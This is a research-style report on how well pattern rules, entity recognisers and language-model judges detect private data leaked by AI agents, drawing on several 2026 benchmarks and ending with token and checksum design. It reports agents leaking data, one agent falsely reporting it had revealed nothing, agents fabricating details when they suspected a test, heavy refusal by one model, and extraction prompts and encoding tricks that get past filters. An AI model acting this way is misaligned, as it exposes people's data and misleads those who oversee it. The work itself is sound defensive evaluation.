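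The detector comparison doesn't include a search for the private values themselves, which would have shown how many of the 184 were copies. The researchers' tests of defences suggest that such a search might have done well. In a separate set of scenarios without attacks, an output sanitizer reduced the share of runs whose final answer leaked private data from 48% to 1%. In 120 further scenarios, a prototype used the same redaction logic to mask private fields outside the allowed set in messages between agents and in shared memory. Leakage there fell from 31.5% to 2.4%.

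The defence results don't show how often agents reworded the private information they leaked, because the description of the prototype fits a filter that searched for either the literal text of private fields or their meaning. If it searched for the literal text, most leaks in those runs must have copied the records, whereas a filter that searched for meaning was closer to a judge than to a rule.

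The patterns raised false alarms on harmless text that had the same format as sensitive data. For example, they flagged the ticket number TIC-987-65-4321 because its digits are grouped like a social security number. The stricter pattern described earlier would not have flagged it.

All five agent models date from 2024: two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. Newer agents may copy more or less of what they read, and we can't tell which from this experiment. The judge is also a 2024 model and has only seven billion parameters, so a current judge would probably miss fewer leaks.

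### Leaks that a check of the final answer misses

Even a perfect detector misses leaks in channels it doesn't read. In the two-agent runs of El Yagoubi and colleagues, 27.2% of final answers contained a leak, compared with 68.8% of messages between agents and 46.7% of shared memory. In 2,076 of the 4,979 traces, a message or the shared memory contained a leak but the final answer did not.

The 2,076 traces are about 60% of those that leaked somewhere. The researchers say that checks on final answers alone miss 41.7% of violations, which understates the problem because 41.7% is the share of all traces, including those in which nothing leaked.

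Every model leaked more often in internal messages than in final answers. GPT-4o leaked in 17.2% of final answers and in the internal messages of 76.8% of runs, compared with 3.3% and 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute this gap to delegation, because a coordinator tends to pass on the full context of a task when the other agent needs only part of it. In healthcare, 62.4% of traces had a clean answer but an internal leak, compared with 24.6% in corporate work.

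How serious these leaks are depends on the organisation. If an agent shares a field that the task doesn't need, the benchmark counts it as a leak, even if the field goes only to another agent in the same system. The researchers call this a breach of data minimisation, the principle of sharing no more data than a task requires, and they don't claim that every case exposes data to an outsider. A clinic that trusts all its agents and secures its logs may accept some of these leaks.

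A filter's position matters as much as its type. The sanitizer that nearly eliminated leaks from final answers left the leak rate in internal messages at 31%, the same as with no defence. A judge in the same position would not have reduced that rate either.

### Five detectors on eleven kinds of personal data

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of detector on a simpler task, using language models without tools. Each prompt contained one made-up personal detail, such as an email address, and asked the model to recall it while reasoning step by step. The assistant's policy was not to repeat personal data, so any repetition in the reasoning or the answer counted as a leak. The experiment ran 100 trials for each combination of six models and eleven types of detail, and 5,697 of the 6,600 outputs contained a leak.

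The researchers ran five detectors over these outputs:

- a set of rules, which looked for signs such as "@" in an email address or 12 to 19 digits in a card number;
- a word-frequency classifier, trained on 2,220 texts, half of them with the personal detail removed;
- GLiNER2, an entity recogniser with 205 million parameters;
- a semantic judge based on OpenAI's o4-mini;
- a semantic judge based on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

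They scored each detector with recall and with F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R). They also calculated a risk-weighted F1, in which card and social security numbers count nine times as much as a name, sex, job title or company, and the remaining types count three times as much.

| Detector | Recall | F1 | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 41.4% | 0.472 | 0.632 |
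| Word-frequency classifier | 32.1% | 0.387 | 0.310 |
| Entity recogniser | 56.0% | 0.544 | 0.841 |
| Judge (o4-mini) | 49.2% | 0.597 | 0.682 |
| Judge (Claude Opus) | 84.8% | 0.854 | 0.741 |

The appendix breaks the results down by model and type of detail. Added up over the six models, the figures for the rules are:

| Type of detail | Leaks | Caught by rules | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 544 | 544 | 100% |
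| MAC address (identifies a network device) | 559 | 559 | 100% |
| Credit card number | 251 | 251 | 100% |
| IP address | 553 | 291 | 53% |
| Phone number | 493 | 257 | 52% |
| Date of birth | 528 | 195 | 37% |
| Social security number | 410 | 132 | 32% |
| Name, sex, job title, company | 2,359 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 5,697 | 2,229 | 39% |

The total is 39%, slightly below the published 41.4%, because the researchers averaged over types and models without weighting them by the number of leaks.

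The rule set has no patterns for names, sex, job titles or companies, the four types that the models leaked most often. These types make up 41% of all leaks, so even perfect patterns for the other seven types would have reached a recall of only 59%. The actual patterns caught two thirds of the leaks they were meant to catch, which gives an overall recall of 39%.

The misses among formatted details probably reflect these particular patterns more than rules in general. For four of the six models, the rules missed exactly 48 IP addresses, which suggests that the misses came from how the dataset writes some addresses, not from how the models repeated them. The rules also looked for a hyphen in social security numbers and a plus sign in phone numbers, so they would have missed numbers written without them.

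*Hardening x402* (2026), which used better patterns, compares detectors on the descriptive data that agents attach to payments. Regular expressions found nearly every email address, bank account number, card number and social security number, with no false alarms. They found 78.1% of phone numbers, missing compact ones such as +14155550182, and none of the names. Adding an entity recogniser and a broader phone detector raised detection to 96.9% for phone numbers and 55.1% for names. Social security numbers were among the rules' best results in this experiment but among their worst in the other, and the rules did poorly on names in both.

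### What the other four detectors missed

Ahrend and colleagues counted a leak only if the original string reappeared, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. A judge therefore got no credit for its main advantage, recognising reworded facts. A filter loaded with the planted details could have caught every leak, because the researchers identified the leaks in the same way. A clinic that holds its patients' names and numbers could build such a filter, but it would have to handle names that are also common words.

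The word-frequency classifier shows that learning from examples isn't enough. It caught 592 of 599 disclosures of a person's sex but only 5 of 584 names. Presumably its training texts often included words such as "female" but lacked most of the names in the test.

The two judges gave very different results, but the researchers changed both the model and the instructions, so the stronger model may not explain the whole difference. The o4-mini judge caught only 38 of 597 job titles, which is poor recall under a policy against repeating any personal data, though someone who considers job titles harmless might not count the rest as misses.

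The Claude Opus judge caught all but four of the 1,090 leaks from Llama 3.3. On the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, it caught none of the 100 IP addresses, 92 MAC addresses or 50 social security numbers. The rules caught 52 of the IP addresses, all of the MAC addresses and 13 of the social security numbers. As a result, the rules had the best risk-weighted score of any detector on that model, 0.637 compared with 0.256 for the Opus judge.

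Ahrend and colleagues suggest that long reasoning hides personal data from detectors by putting it into contexts that change its meaning. That can't be the whole explanation, because all these leaks contained the original string. A search for colons was enough to find the MAC addresses. Whatever made the judge miss them, the result is a good reason to keep patterns for identifiers that have a format, even alongside a strong judge.

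The entity recogniser's results are harder to interpret because its recall is 56.0% in the main results, but the per-type counts in the appendix add up to 97%, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two. The higher figure partly reflects indiscriminate flagging. Only one of DeepSeek-R1's 100 card-number outputs contained the card number, and the recogniser caught it. Its recall of 100% and F1 of 0.02 on those outputs imply that it flagged about 99 of them.

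The test as a whole rewards such behaviour, because 86% of the outputs were leaks. By the counts in the appendix, a detector that flagged every output would have an average F1 of about 0.90. That is higher than all five scores in the main results and close to the entity recogniser's average of 0.92 in the appendix. The recall figures still show which types of detail each detector can recognise, but the F1 scores are a poor guide to how a detector would perform on an agent whose outputs are mostly harmless.

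### Outputs that copy the secret

Rules did best in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, where exact matching missed only 12 of 100 leaks and raised no false alarms on the 100 harmless outputs. The researchers tried to extract private records through the agents' memory, retrieved documents and tools, and labeled each leak by hand as partial or complete. Exact matching caught all 88 complete leaks and missed all 12 partial ones.

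Two features of the experiment favoured exact matching. The first is that the attack prompts could ask for "exact", "verbatim" or "raw json" text, and an agent that complies with such a request copies the record. When the researchers removed the extraction instructions from the prompts for tool-using agents, the share of attempts that leaked something fell from 27–100% to 0–7%, depending on the model and channel. These rates count only exact matches, so some agents may have kept leaking in their own words after the prompts stopped asking for a copy.

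The matcher also had access to the secrets. It converted each output and the records that the agent had retrieved in that run to a standard form, then compared them. A pattern search without those records would have had to recognise a snippet of a document or an old user query, which can look like any other text. The 88% is therefore the recall of a filter that has the secrets to compare against, and it can't be used to estimate the recall of a list of regular expressions.

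This result is most relevant to someone worried about deliberate extraction, since an attacker often wants an exact copy. But an attacker who suspects a filter can ask for the record in another language or in encoded form. El Yagoubi and colleagues list such encoding tricks among their attacks but don't report a separate success rate for them.

### Why the measured recall of rules varies so widely

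The three results are compatible once recall is split into two factors. Let q be the share of leaks in which the output repeats the private value literally, apart from trivial changes such as capitals. Let c be the share of those copied values that the rules cover, either because they have a pattern that fits or because they hold the value itself. If the rules catch no reworded leaks, then

recall = q × c

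| Experiment | Copied leaks (q) | Copied values covered (c) | Recall of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* | 88% | 100%, since the matcher held the secrets | 88% |
| Ahrend and colleagues | 100%, by definition | 39% | 39% |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | not measured | not measured | 18% |

The lowest figure, 18% recall, is hard to interpret without the missing entries. The agents may have reworded most of what they leaked, in which case no list of exact values would have helped much. They may instead have copied most of it, with the patterns covering few of the copied values. Loading the private records into the filter would then have raised recall a great deal. The researchers' examples support rewording, but the success of their sanitizer is compatible with copying.

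An organisation has a good deal of control over c, because it can write better patterns, load values from its own records and allow for different ways of writing them. *POLAR-Bench* (2026), which measures how well agents withhold forbidden details in conversation, describes a thorough matcher. It ignores case, spacing and punctuation, and recognises several formats for dates, sums of money and phone numbers. For long phrases, it can fall back on checking how many of the words appear in order. It also joins all of an agent's replies before searching, so it can find a value that the agent split across messages.

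With Smith's record loaded, such a matcher would find his social security number with or without hyphens, but would miss a treatment that the agent described in its own words. How often the agent copies what it reads determines q. That frequency depends on the agent, the task and the user's request, and the people who run the filter have much less influence over it. An agent has reason to copy when it fills in a claim form, but to summarise when it explains an absence to an employer.

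Types of secrets that people usually consider easy to detect also include some with no fixed format. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) examines private comments that researchers leave in the source files of their papers, and gives the example of a sentence that names PROJECT-765 as the user of a code repository and Leaky5678 as the password. Standard patterns for API keys would not match that password. A filter with the password on its list would find it, and a language model can identify it from the sentence.

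That study tested language models on 300 invented comments, 200 of them sensitive. Many of the models found at least one sensitive item in a comment but had trouble finding all the items. Finding one is enough for a filter that blocks the whole message, but a filter that deletes only the sensitive parts would let the missed items through.

### Business secrets

Plans, disputes and negotiations rarely have a fixed format, and often no database stores them as separate values that a filter could load. El Yagoubi and colleagues' 250 corporate scenarios include mergers and internal investigations, but their comparison of detectors combines all four domains, so it gives no separate figure for business secrets.

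Ogundoyin and Ikram come closest to comparing detectors on the same outputs. Their 485 scenarios include values that are sensitive only because of their meaning, such as a pending lawsuit or a strategic decision. Rules combined with an entity recogniser found 36.0% of these values. A semantic judge caught 39 of 40 sampled disclosures and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless controls.

The 36.0% is higher than the other results for patterns might suggest, possibly because sentences about lawsuits and deals often name a company or a person, which an entity recogniser can flag without detecting the secret itself. The judge's score comes from a small sample. With 20 controls, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless message in ten would still have about a 12% chance of flagging none of them. The difference in recall, however, is too large for sampling error to explain.

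They also compared complete filters on agents that pass information to one another. The figures are the share of protected values that still reached an unauthorised recipient, over all types of value:

| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 96.7% |
| Presidio, an open-source tool that combines patterns with an entity recogniser | 35.5% |
| Redaction of every detected value | 28.3% |
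| Redaction only when the recipient is unauthorised | 29.25% |

Presidio stopped nearly two thirds of the disclosures without any information about the recipient, so a conventional filter was still useful here. Taking the recipient into account made almost no difference to the number of leaks that got through, but it preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% when the filter redacted everything it detected.

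In 95.5% of the disclosures that the recipient-aware filter let through, it failed because it didn't detect the protected value. In the other 4.5%, it couldn't establish who the recipient was.

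## Experiments on what agents disclose during routine work

In four experiments from 2026, agents did ordinary office or personal tasks with no attacker trying to extract anything. None of the experiments included a test of regular expressions on the results, but the reports on all four describe what the agents had to withhold. Those descriptions give some evidence of how many leaks have a format that regular expressions could match.

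### Twelve tasks in two test environments

Baek and colleagues published their evaluation for the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes in June 2026. Each institute designed six tasks, then ran all twelve in a test environment it had built independently. Three unnamed agents attempted every task ten times in each environment, for a total of 720 runs. Two agents used large closed models and one used a large open-weight model. A fourth model played the user and, with separate instructions, judged the results.

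For each task, the researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. Some covered correctness, such as whether the agent had booked the right time, and others covered whether it handled data safely. The judge marked a safety criterion as not applicable if the agent never took the relevant step, such as sending an email, because otherwise an agent that did nothing would have looked perfectly safe.

The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion of both kinds.

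| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run in Korea | Korea's tasks, run in Singapore | Korea's tasks, run in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Most failed runs broke only a few criteria. Agents met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. The published counts add up to 391 of 678 runs (58%) in which the agent met every applicable safety criterion. The other 42% contained at least one failure in handling data. Some of these failures were not disclosures, since an agent could also fail by reading records it didn't need.

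Human reviewers read a tenth of the runs and found that the agents were good at recognising passwords and API keys as sensitive. The agents tended to disclose information when the user pushed for it or when only the context made sharing it improper. If that holds more widely, agents already withhold much of what a format filter would catch, and most of the remaining leaks are ones it would miss. In the tech support task, however, agents put a user's access tokens into emails to colleagues, which a pattern for tokens could have stopped.

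### Supplier details and a customer's risk flag

One of Singapore's tasks shows that an agent can do its work correctly but not safely. A customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's details and prices, which the agent is not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs, agents A and C met every correctness criterion for this task, but neither was fully safe in any of its ten runs. Agent B was fully safe in all ten. Agents A and C did little better in Korea's environment, where at most a fifth of their runs were fully safe.

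A pattern for sums of money would match the supplier's price, but also the price the customer paid. Supplier names have no common format for a pattern to match. The company has both the names and the supplier prices in a database, so it could load them into an exact-match filter. Because this agent's replies go to customers, the rule could simply block any reply that contains a supplier name. Exact matching would probably work well for names but less well for prices, since the same figure can appear in an order for a legitimate reason.

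In the refund task, a customer had an internal risk flag, so a supervisor had to review the refund. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should keep the flag from the customer. It then sent the customer a message giving a risk level of "critical", a watchlist status of "flagged" and a note about past refunds, and afterwards reported that it had revealed none of this.

A general PII filter could have found the email address and street address in that message, but the customer had just supplied both, so removing them would have protected nobody and left the risk flag in place. A keyword list could have caught the risk flag, because the agent had copied database field names such as `internal_risk_level`, which have no place in a message to a customer. The list would have missed the same disclosure if the agent had written "our records show some concerns about your account".

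### Protected items with and without a format

The following table sorts the protected items of all twelve tasks, based on the published task descriptions. Baek and colleagues do not report this analysis. An item counts as having a format if a company could write a usable pattern for it. This definition favors filters, because it includes dates of birth, which look like any other date, and internal hostnames, which a pattern can find only if they share an ending.

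| Task | Items with a format | Items without a format |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding from colleagues' files | API key, card details | Health details, personal passwords |
| Onboarding under a data policy | Any identifiers in the personal data | Salaries, payroll files, details of staff who have already started |
| Meeting with a partner firm | None | Plan to sue, remark about the partner's resources |
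| Delayed delivery | None | Supplier names and prices |
| Refund | Any card numbers in the billing data | Risk flags, internal notes, policy details |
| Tech support | Access tokens | Other internal data |
| Security triage | IP addresses, ports, hostnames, tokens | Network structure, exploit details |
| Moving software settings to a public repository | Deployment tokens, SSH keys, API keys, server addresses | Some environment settings |
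| Passing a VIP customer to two partners | Phone numbers, national registration numbers, email addresses, card numbers, API keys | Names, customer grade, contract plan, payment status, internal notes |
| Flight booking | Passport number, card number, date of birth | Unneeded reservation details |
| Report on a software team's work | Deployment tokens, server addresses, any identifiers in user data | Other personal data about users |
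| Public help articles | Any identifiers in customer data | Internal memos, administrator-only information |

A filter that caught every item in the middle column would still miss at least one kind of protected item in each of the twelve tasks, and in the meeting and delivery tasks there would be nothing for it to catch. Health details could still reach a new employee, a customer could learn about a risk flag, and the delivery partner could learn a customer's grade.

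Some items in the right-hand column are easier to find than others. A password has no fixed format, but the word "password" often appears next to it. A customer grade is a stored value, but it may be just "VIP", which also appears in harmless text. A plan to sue may exist only as a sentence in someone's notes.

The table counts kinds of item, so it doesn't show what share of the actual leaks had a format, but the scores for two of Korea's tasks suggest that the share could be substantial. Security triage and the move to a public repository, which involve more technical secrets than the other tasks, were among the least safe. In Korea's tests, each agent was fully safe in 10% of its triage runs and at most 10% of its repository runs, although the agents met between 81% and 100% of the correctness criteria. The published scores don't show which safety criteria failed, so the agents may have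 published tokens, which a scanner would catch, or descriptions of the network, which it would miss.

A regex would also work well for one part of the VIP task. The delivery partner may have the customer's phone number only in masked form, and a regex can easily distinguish a masked number from a complete one.

Rules can also check the recipient instead of the text. In the onboarding task, a few agents guessed email addresses instead of looking them up. Six times an agent wrote to an address at angsana.com when the company's domain was angsanacapital.com, and twice agents invented other domains. The content of such an email might be appropriate for the intended reader, so even a judge that interpreted the text correctly could miss the error. A rule that compares the address with the staff directory would catch it.

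### Errors by the automated judge

Baek and colleagues preferred a judge to pattern rules because a judge can recognise reworded secrets. But a regex can also search tool calls, and it could largely have checked their own example of a well-worded criterion, that no API keys appeared in any email. It would have been of little use for the criterion about Volono and the lawsuit.

The human reviewers checked the judge on 408 criteria from each institute's runs. They agreed with it on 405 of Singapore's (99.3%) and 390 of Korea's (95.6%). In Singapore's sample, they agreed with it on only 91.7% of whole runs, which fits three disagreements spread over three of 36 runs. A run has to pass about eleven criteria, so a low error rate per criterion leads to a higher one per run.

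Most disagreements between the judge and the human reviewer were over interpretation. In one run, the agent had to summarise the issues in a code repository while removing sensitive data, but it read only the issue titles. The judge counted this as safe because an agent that never opened the issues couldn't leak their contents. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the run hadn't tested the agent's ability to remove secrets. Counting such runs as safe makes agents look safer than they are.

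High agreement is also easier to reach when the criteria already name the secret and the forbidden recipient. The judge had to check whether particular facts appeared in particular messages, without working out which facts in a company's files were confidential. A disclosure that no criterion mentioned would not have affected the score.

### A planned acquisition and a walk-away rent

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, tested nine models on 125 workplace tasks. In these tasks, the agent writes to superiors, subordinates, peers, other departments or outsiders. In the standard setting, it searches simulated mail, chat and notes, where it can find four items that the message needs and four that the agent should withhold. A language model wrote most of the tasks, and another generated the items, simulated the tools and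 judged the messages. Three office workers who checked a sample agreed with 82.5% to 95% of the labels for what the agent could share.

Depending on the model, between 15.8% and 50.9% of the messages disclosed at least one item that the agent should have withheld. Counted by item, the leak rate ranged from 6.1% to 26.7%. The safest model, DeepSeek-R1, included only 53% of the information that its messages needed, so its low leak rate partly reflects incomplete messages. GPT-5 included 93% and disclosed something it should have withheld in 27.8% of its messages. These rates are probably too low, because in 38 of the 43 cases where the judge disagreed with the majority of human annotators, the judge had missed a leak.

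All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may leak less, so the kinds of protected information are more useful here than the leak rates. Fu and colleagues sort the protected items into nine types, and only three of the definitions mention anything that usually has a fixed format: security credentials, customers' identifiers and contact details, and banking details. Even those types are mixed, since the one with credentials also covers source code and incident reports, and the one with banking details also covers budgets and price analyses. Legal, personnel and financial records together make up just over half of the protected items.

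Grok-3, the leakiest model in the benchmark, had a leak rate of 36% for drafts and tentative proposals, 32% for executive strategy, 24% for technical material and 23% for customer data. Technical material and customer data, which contain more formatted items, leaked somewhat less but still often.

Two emails that the benchmark reproduces in full show what such leaks look like. In the first, a procurement manager asks for help negotiating a discount from a software supplier. The agent's email mentions a planned acquisition that could raise the number of users from 400 to about 560. The company had not announced the acquisition, and the supplier could use the news when setting its price. Nothing in the sentence has a format that a pattern could match. A keyword rule would have caught it if someone had thought to include "acquisition".

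In the second email, a manager wants to extend an office lease. The agent offers the landlord $50 per square foot, as it should, but also reveals that the company's ceiling is $52 and that it will walk away above $54. All three figures have the same format, so a pattern for prices would flag the offer along with the two secret ones. Blocking the term sheet wouldn't have worked either, because it contained all three figures and the agent needed it to make the offer. A company could add the secret figures to a filter, but it would have to do so for every negotiation.

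The user's instructions also affect how much an agent discloses. GPT-5 leaked more when it was told to be thorough, and its rate of improper messages nearly doubled when the instructions listed material to include. In one published instruction of the second type, a manager tells the agent to mention that management has discussed putting the recipient on a performance improvement plan. The benchmark counts compliance as a violation, although some companies would say the manager had the authority to disclose this. A filter would see the same message whether the manager had decided to tell the employee or the agent had leaked it.

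### To-do lists and private appointments

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) studied agents that work across a person's calendar, messages, to-do list and other applications. Their benchmark has 117 scenarios with everyday requests, such as sending a manager a status update. Each scenario lists what the agent must include and what it must leave out. Fifteen agents attempted every scenario. For each one, they received the contents of the applications as text and wrote one final message or calendar entry.

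On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of the scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. The rates ranged from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the best at including what the task needed. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8%, partly because it refused or deflected 41.9% of the requests. Two GPT-5.6 models, released after the benchmark was built, leaked in 28.1% and 45.0% of the scenarios they didn't refuse.

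Most of the leaked material in the published examples concerns ordinary private life. One agent summarised a to-do list and included a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy. Other scenarios put fertility appointments next to work items. In a test where agents operated the applications through their normal interface, Claude Opus 4.7 sent a user's manager all twelve items on a to-do list, including the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a colleague confidential notes about three employees, one of them about prenatal screening results.

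Goel and Gurevych group the 117 scenarios into seven themes. Only the description of the engineering theme, which has 18 scenarios, mentions API keys or other technical secrets. In the other 99 scenarios, a format filter would have little to detect apart from an occasional phone number or address.

The leaks were not necessarily hard to recognise. The researchers scored every message with both a language model and a text matcher that held the list of forbidden items. The matcher looked for exact or nearly exact copies, yet the two agreed on whether a leak had occurred in 97.7% of cases, so the agents must have copied at least one forbidden item closely in most of the messages that leaked. This result provides the evidence on copying that El Yagoubi and colleagues' comparison lacked, but it comes from tasks that invite copying, such as passing on a list. The matcher did miss some rewordings,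 including "PIP" for "Performance Improvement Plan".

The matcher was so accurate because someone had already listed, for every scenario, which items the recipient shouldn't see. An ordinary filter would not have that list. A user could load a whole to-do list into a filter, but it would then block mentions of timesheet approvals as well as the vet. Marking each item as private or work-related would help, but someone would have to do this for every new entry. Even then, a reminder about a family dinner may be fine in a message to one colleague and unwelcome in a message to another.

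Replacing the matcher with a language model doesn't remove this problem, because a model that understands the text can still lack the context. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model read each draft and delete what looked private, without telling it what the task was. Across three agents, the leak rate fell from 37.7% to 10.2%. But the share of scenarios in which the message contained everything the task required also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the model deleted necessary items too.

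Asking the agents themselves to consider the context worked much better. When their instructions required them to name the recipient and what would be appropriate for that person before writing, the leak rate among requests they didn't refuse fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The share of scenarios with a complete message rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Unlike the separate model, the agents knew the task. They still leaked in about one scenario in six, so an organisation might want a further check, but that check would also need information about the task.

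### Secrets with a "CONFIDENTIAL" label

Companies often mark sensitive documents with words such as "CONFIDENTIAL", which seem easy for a keyword filter to detect. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether such labels help. The benchmark mainly measures whether agents read more than a task requires. After each task, the researchers disabled the agent's tools and asked it about a particular secret, and a judge decided whether the answer disclosed it.

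In 44 of the 1,182 cases, the text of the secret itself included a label of the form "CONFIDENTIAL: [role] ONLY" and an instruction not to share the information with some other party. Agents that respected such labels should have disclosed the secret less often in these cases, but only three of the ten did. GPT-5.1 disclosed it in 18.2% of the labelled cases and 25.7% of the others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclosed it more often with a label (61.4%) than without (51.5%). Averaged over all ten agents, the rates were 36.4% with a label and 34.6% without.

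Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that the labels gave no reliable protection against leakage, but don't support their conclusion that labels make it worse. With 44 cases, one case moves an agent's rate by 2.3 percentage points, and none of the ten differences between labelled and unlabelled cases is as large as two standard errors. The labelled cases also contain different secrets from the unlabelled ones, so the differences may have nothing to do with the labels, as they acknowledge in the appendix.

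The comparison tests whether a label restrains an agent, but a filter on the agent's output can find the label only if the agent repeats it. Someone who asks whether a patient wanted to leave a clinical trial will usually get an answer about the patient, without the banner from the top of the file. An agent that refuses may well mention the label, as in "I can't share that, because the record is confidential". A keyword filter would then flag the refusal and pass the disclosure. To avoid this kind of error, the benchmark instructs its judge not to count a bare label as a leak, and to ignore the label when checking whether the rest of the text discloses anything.

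Rules based on labels are more promising if they apply before the agent reads the file. In another 163 cases, the benchmark includes a file that the task doesn't need, with a warning in its name or description. A simple rule could stop the file tool from opening it, so the agent couldn't reword its contents later. Zhang and colleagues recommend controls of this kind, along with tools that return only the fields a task needs. The rule would protect only labelled files, and it would need an exception for tasks that require one.

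The benchmark's scoring follows a similar division. It detects what an agent has read by searching the tool results for listed items, which usually appear there exactly as stored. It uses a language model to detect what the agent has disclosed, because an answer can paraphrase the secret, give part of an identifier or state an inference.

Its disclosure rates are weak evidence about everyday messages, since they depend on a question aimed at the secret. GPT-5.1 disclosed a protected fact in about 6% of its ordinary answers and in 25% of its answers to the follow-up question, based on the sum of the published categories. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 23% and 58%.

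### What simulated tasks cannot show

Benchmark writers choose which secrets to include, so the mix of secrets in a benchmark doesn't show how often agents leak each kind at work. Fu and colleagues normally gave their agents equal numbers of forbidden and necessary items, but in a real mailbox most search results may be neither. Goel and Gurevych generated many variations on everyday requests and kept those in which three test models tended to finish the task while leaking something serious. They warn that the resulting rates are useful for comparing agents but don't estimate the rates in ordinary use.

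Simulated users can also distort a run. In the flight-booking task, an agent told the user that it couldn't find the reservation, and the model playing the user invented a confirmation number and flight times, which the agent then used. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began to act as an assistant and offered to do the agent's job, though most of these role reversals ended on their own after a few turns. Baek and colleagues reduced such errors by giving the simulated user more background.

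Some agents noticed the situation was artificial. When a booking site wouldn't open, one decided it was in a test environment and made up reservation details to put in the calendar. Agents rarely said explicitly that they suspected a test, and did so only in the flight-booking task. An agent that suspects a test without saying so would be harder to spot, and it might treat the private data differently than it would treat real data.

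The test environment can change the result considerably. On Singapore's six tasks, agent B was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's, although both institutes used the same model and scoring criteria. The setups differed in how they connected the tools and how the agent spoke to the user. If such details can change the score by 23 percentage points, a company's own mail system and instructions could change it at least as much.

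## Records from deployed systems: where pattern scanning works

Unlike benchmark results, records from deployed systems don't depend on which secrets a benchmark writer chose. The most complete of these records cover credentials, because companies that host code search it for leaked keys and passwords.

Rules work better on credentials than on most private data. A key with one wrong character doesn't work, so a leak of a usable key has to contain an exact copy or an encoding of one. In the formula recall = q × c, this puts q, the share of copied leaks, close to 1. The company that issues a key can also choose a format that programs recognise easily, which raises c, the share of copied values that the rules cover.

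The recipient rarely matters either, unless it is the service that the key unlocks. An agent that charges a customer's card has to send the key to the payment company, so a filter on tool arguments must allow that one destination.

### A token with a prefix and a checksum

Many of GitHub's older access tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, meaning digits and the letters a to f. Programs also use strings of exactly that form as fingerprints of files and code changes, so a scanner couldn't tell a token from a fingerprint. In 2021 GitHub introduced a format that is also 40 characters long but has four parts:

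- three letters, `gh` for the company and one for the type of token, such as `p` for a personal access token;
- an underscore, which standard Base64, a common way of writing data as text, doesn't use;
- 30 random letters and digits;
- a six-character checksum.

This regex describes a personal access token:

`\bghp_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}\b`

A scanner first searches for that shape. It then computes the checksum with CRC32, a standard formula that turns text into a 32-bit number, and writes the number in letters and digits. If the result differs from the last six characters, the string isn't a genuine token. Six random characters would match about once in 57 billion attempts (62⁶). GitHub forecast that the prefix alone would bring false positives down to 0.5%, and that the checksum would remove nearly all the rest without a lookup in its database.

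The recognisable parts didn't make the tokens easier to guess. GitHub measures this by the logarithm of the number of tokens it could issue, in bits:

old format: 40 × log₂ 16 = 160 bits

new format: 30 × log₂ 62 ≈ 178 bits

The new tokens have ten fewer random characters, but each character comes from a larger alphabet. According to GitHub, npm, the main JavaScript package registry, later adopted the same design with its own prefix, which raised its tokens from 128 to 178 bits.

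Anyone can compute a CRC32, so a programmer who needs a realistic fake token for a test can make one that passes. The checksum rules out accidental matches, but it doesn't prove that GitHub issued the token.

### The Luhn check on a card number

Payment card numbers have a weaker checksum, the Luhn check. Starting from the right, a program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. Here is the calculation for 4012 8888 8888 1881, a number that payment companies publish for testing:

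| Digit | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every second digit doubled | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Minus 9 if above 9 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The bottom row adds up to 90, so the number passes. If someone mistypes the last digit as 2, the total becomes 91 and the number fails. The check catches every single-digit error, because two different digits in the same place never give the same value in the bottom row.

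One in ten unrelated 16-digit numbers still passes the Luhn check, so adding the check to a 16-digit pattern removes about 90% of the false alarms from order numbers and the like. The check can't remove the false alarm from the test number in the table, which is a correctly formed card number but can't be used to access anyone's money.

### Entropy tests for random-looking strings

Some keys have neither a prefix nor a checksum, but they do look random. Scanners measure this with the entropy of the string's characters:

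H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0. The string "password", in which only the s repeats, scores 2.75. A string of eight different characters scores 3, the maximum for that length. A scanner flags strings that score above a chosen cut-off.

The test works poorly on short strings because "password" scores close to the maximum for its length, and "abcdefgh" reaches it. It works better on long strings, where English letters score a little above 4 and random letters and digits approach 6.

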